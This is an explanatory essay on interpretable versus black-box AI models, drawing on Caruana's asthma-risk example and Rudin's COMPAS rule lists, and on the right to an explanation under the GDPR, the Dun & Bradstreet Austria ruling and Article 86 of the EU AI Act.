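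A model can do well on tests for the wrong reasons. The standard example comes from Rich Caruana and colleagues, who worked on models that predict which pneumonia patients will die. In the records, patients with asthma were less likely to die than others because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. With invented figures, perhaps 5% of asthmatics died in intensive care and 10% of other patients died on ordinary wards, but 20% of asthmatics would have died without the extra care. A model that learned from these records would correctly rate asthmatics as low-risk. It would also pass any test on similar records, since the asthmatics in them had been in intensive care too. But if a hospital used the model to decide whom to send home, asthmatics would lose that care and more of them would die.

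London replies that the model accurately predicts deaths under current care, and that the mistake is to use it for a different task. That is true, and it is why a record should always state the task. But somebody has to notice that the tasks differ. The researchers noticed because a readable model trained on the same records contained a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death, which any doctor could see was dangerous. They would not have seen the same flaw by inspecting a neural network. A trial that sent patients home would also have exposed the flaw, but only after harming some of them.

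### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that developers should stop trying to explain black-box models used for high-stakes decisions and instead build models that people can read. She objects that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful, because if it did everything the original model does, nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

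Rudin also denies that people must usually give up accuracy to get a readable model, at least when the data are tables with meaningful columns. Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. An algorithm that searches for short lists of rules produced one that predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
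- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS on records from one Florida county. Rudin thinks such cases are common, because when many models fit the data about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple. She proposes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if a readable model performs as well.

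That proposal is hard to dispute when accuracy is equal, since users lose nothing by choosing the readable model and experts can catch problems like the one with asthma. The choice is harder when the readable model is less accurate. For images and language, the most accurate models are generally neural networks, and a drop of one percentage point in accuracy means 100 more mistakes in every 10,000 diagnoses. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", unless some other benefit makes up for the mistakes.

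He also warns that readable models can mislead. A doctor who reads that asthma goes with lower risk may conclude that asthma protects people. The apartment-price experiments also showed that users can still miss the errors of a model they can read. Rudin's case is therefore stronger for developers and auditors, who have time to study a model before anyone uses it, than for a doctor treating a patient.

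### The affected person's question

Rudin's rules classify a 19-year-old man with no earlier offences as likely to be arrested again. He can see that this is because of his age and sex, and can argue that a court shouldn't hold those against him. A long record of accurate predictions wouldn't answer his objection, which doesn't depend on how often the system is right.

The user of a system and a person affected by its output need different things. A bank deciding whether to use a credit score needs evidence that the score is reliable. A customer whom the bank turns down wants to know why, whether the bank had her details right, and what she can do about it. Even if the score is right 99% of the time, she may be in the other 1%, and she can't show that unless she knows what the score was based on. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI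 decision making* (2026) that without reasons, people can't challenge mistaken or discriminatory decisions about credit, insurance, jobs and housing.

People can't act on some of the reasons they are given for a decision. Aydın and colleagues give the example of a job applicant who learns that she would have got the job if she had been younger. They warn that this may simply turn her against the system, but it would be very useful to her lawyer if she challenged the decision.

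The reliability of a medical AI system can justify a doctor in believing its diagnosis, but it doesn't give the patient everything she needs to choose a treatment. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that once AI systems are more accurate than doctors, doctors will have at least a provisional duty to align their verdicts with the systems'. But a patient has to decide whether a treatment is worth its side effects, and her doctor can't help much if all he can tell her is that the system is usually right.

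### What European law requires

EU law mainly addresses the affected person's question. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it showed her suggested that her credit was very good.

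The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The Court held that this amounts to a right to an explanation. Even if its system is complicated, the company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data it used and how.

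The Court also held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets the duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. A full retrace would therefore fail the legal test even if the company could provide one. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how much a change in her data would have changed the result.

A company can provide that kind of explanation even for an opaque model, by changing the inputs and running the model again. But the words "actually applied" require more than a plausible explanation. A summary that matches the model only most of the time might not be enough, and as the example of rain and roadworks showed, changing one input at a time can miss what matters.

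The woman also had reason to doubt that the explanation was true. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose its formula, and scores it had calculated in the six months before and after hers, so that the woman could check the explanation. The Court of Justice ruled that a company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. It also held that Austria can't keep a general rule that trade secrets come first. An affected person may therefore have to rely on someone else to check the explanation, much as a user relies on a proof checker.

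Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right, which also covers decisions that a person makes with the help of AI. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* (2026), it applies to high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes many uses in employment, education and access to essential services. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations". These must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the text doesn't mention the model's inner workings. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

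It is less clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Amendments to the Act, known as the AI Omnibus, took effect in July 2026 and postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. The rules that classify Annex III systems and set requirements for them now apply from 2 December 2027 (Council of the European Union, 2026). The amendments don't change or postpone Article 86, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026. So the right to an explanation has formally applied since August.

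The right to an explanation under Article 86 may have little practical effect for some time. The rules that determine which systems count as high-risk don't yet apply. The amended Act also exempts organisations that use high-risk systems put on the market before those rules start, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make such systems comply. Read literally, these provisions mean that a bank with an older scoring system may owe its customers no explanation under Article 86 even in 2028, although the GDPR would still protect them if the decision was fully automated.

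Optimisers are not exempt as a class. The Omnibus's list of technologies for the bodies that assess high-risk systems includes "search and optimisation". Annex III covers software that allocates work according to people's behaviour or personal characteristics. A driver might therefore have a right to an explanation if his rounds depend on a prediction of how fast he works, but probably not if they depend only on the map.
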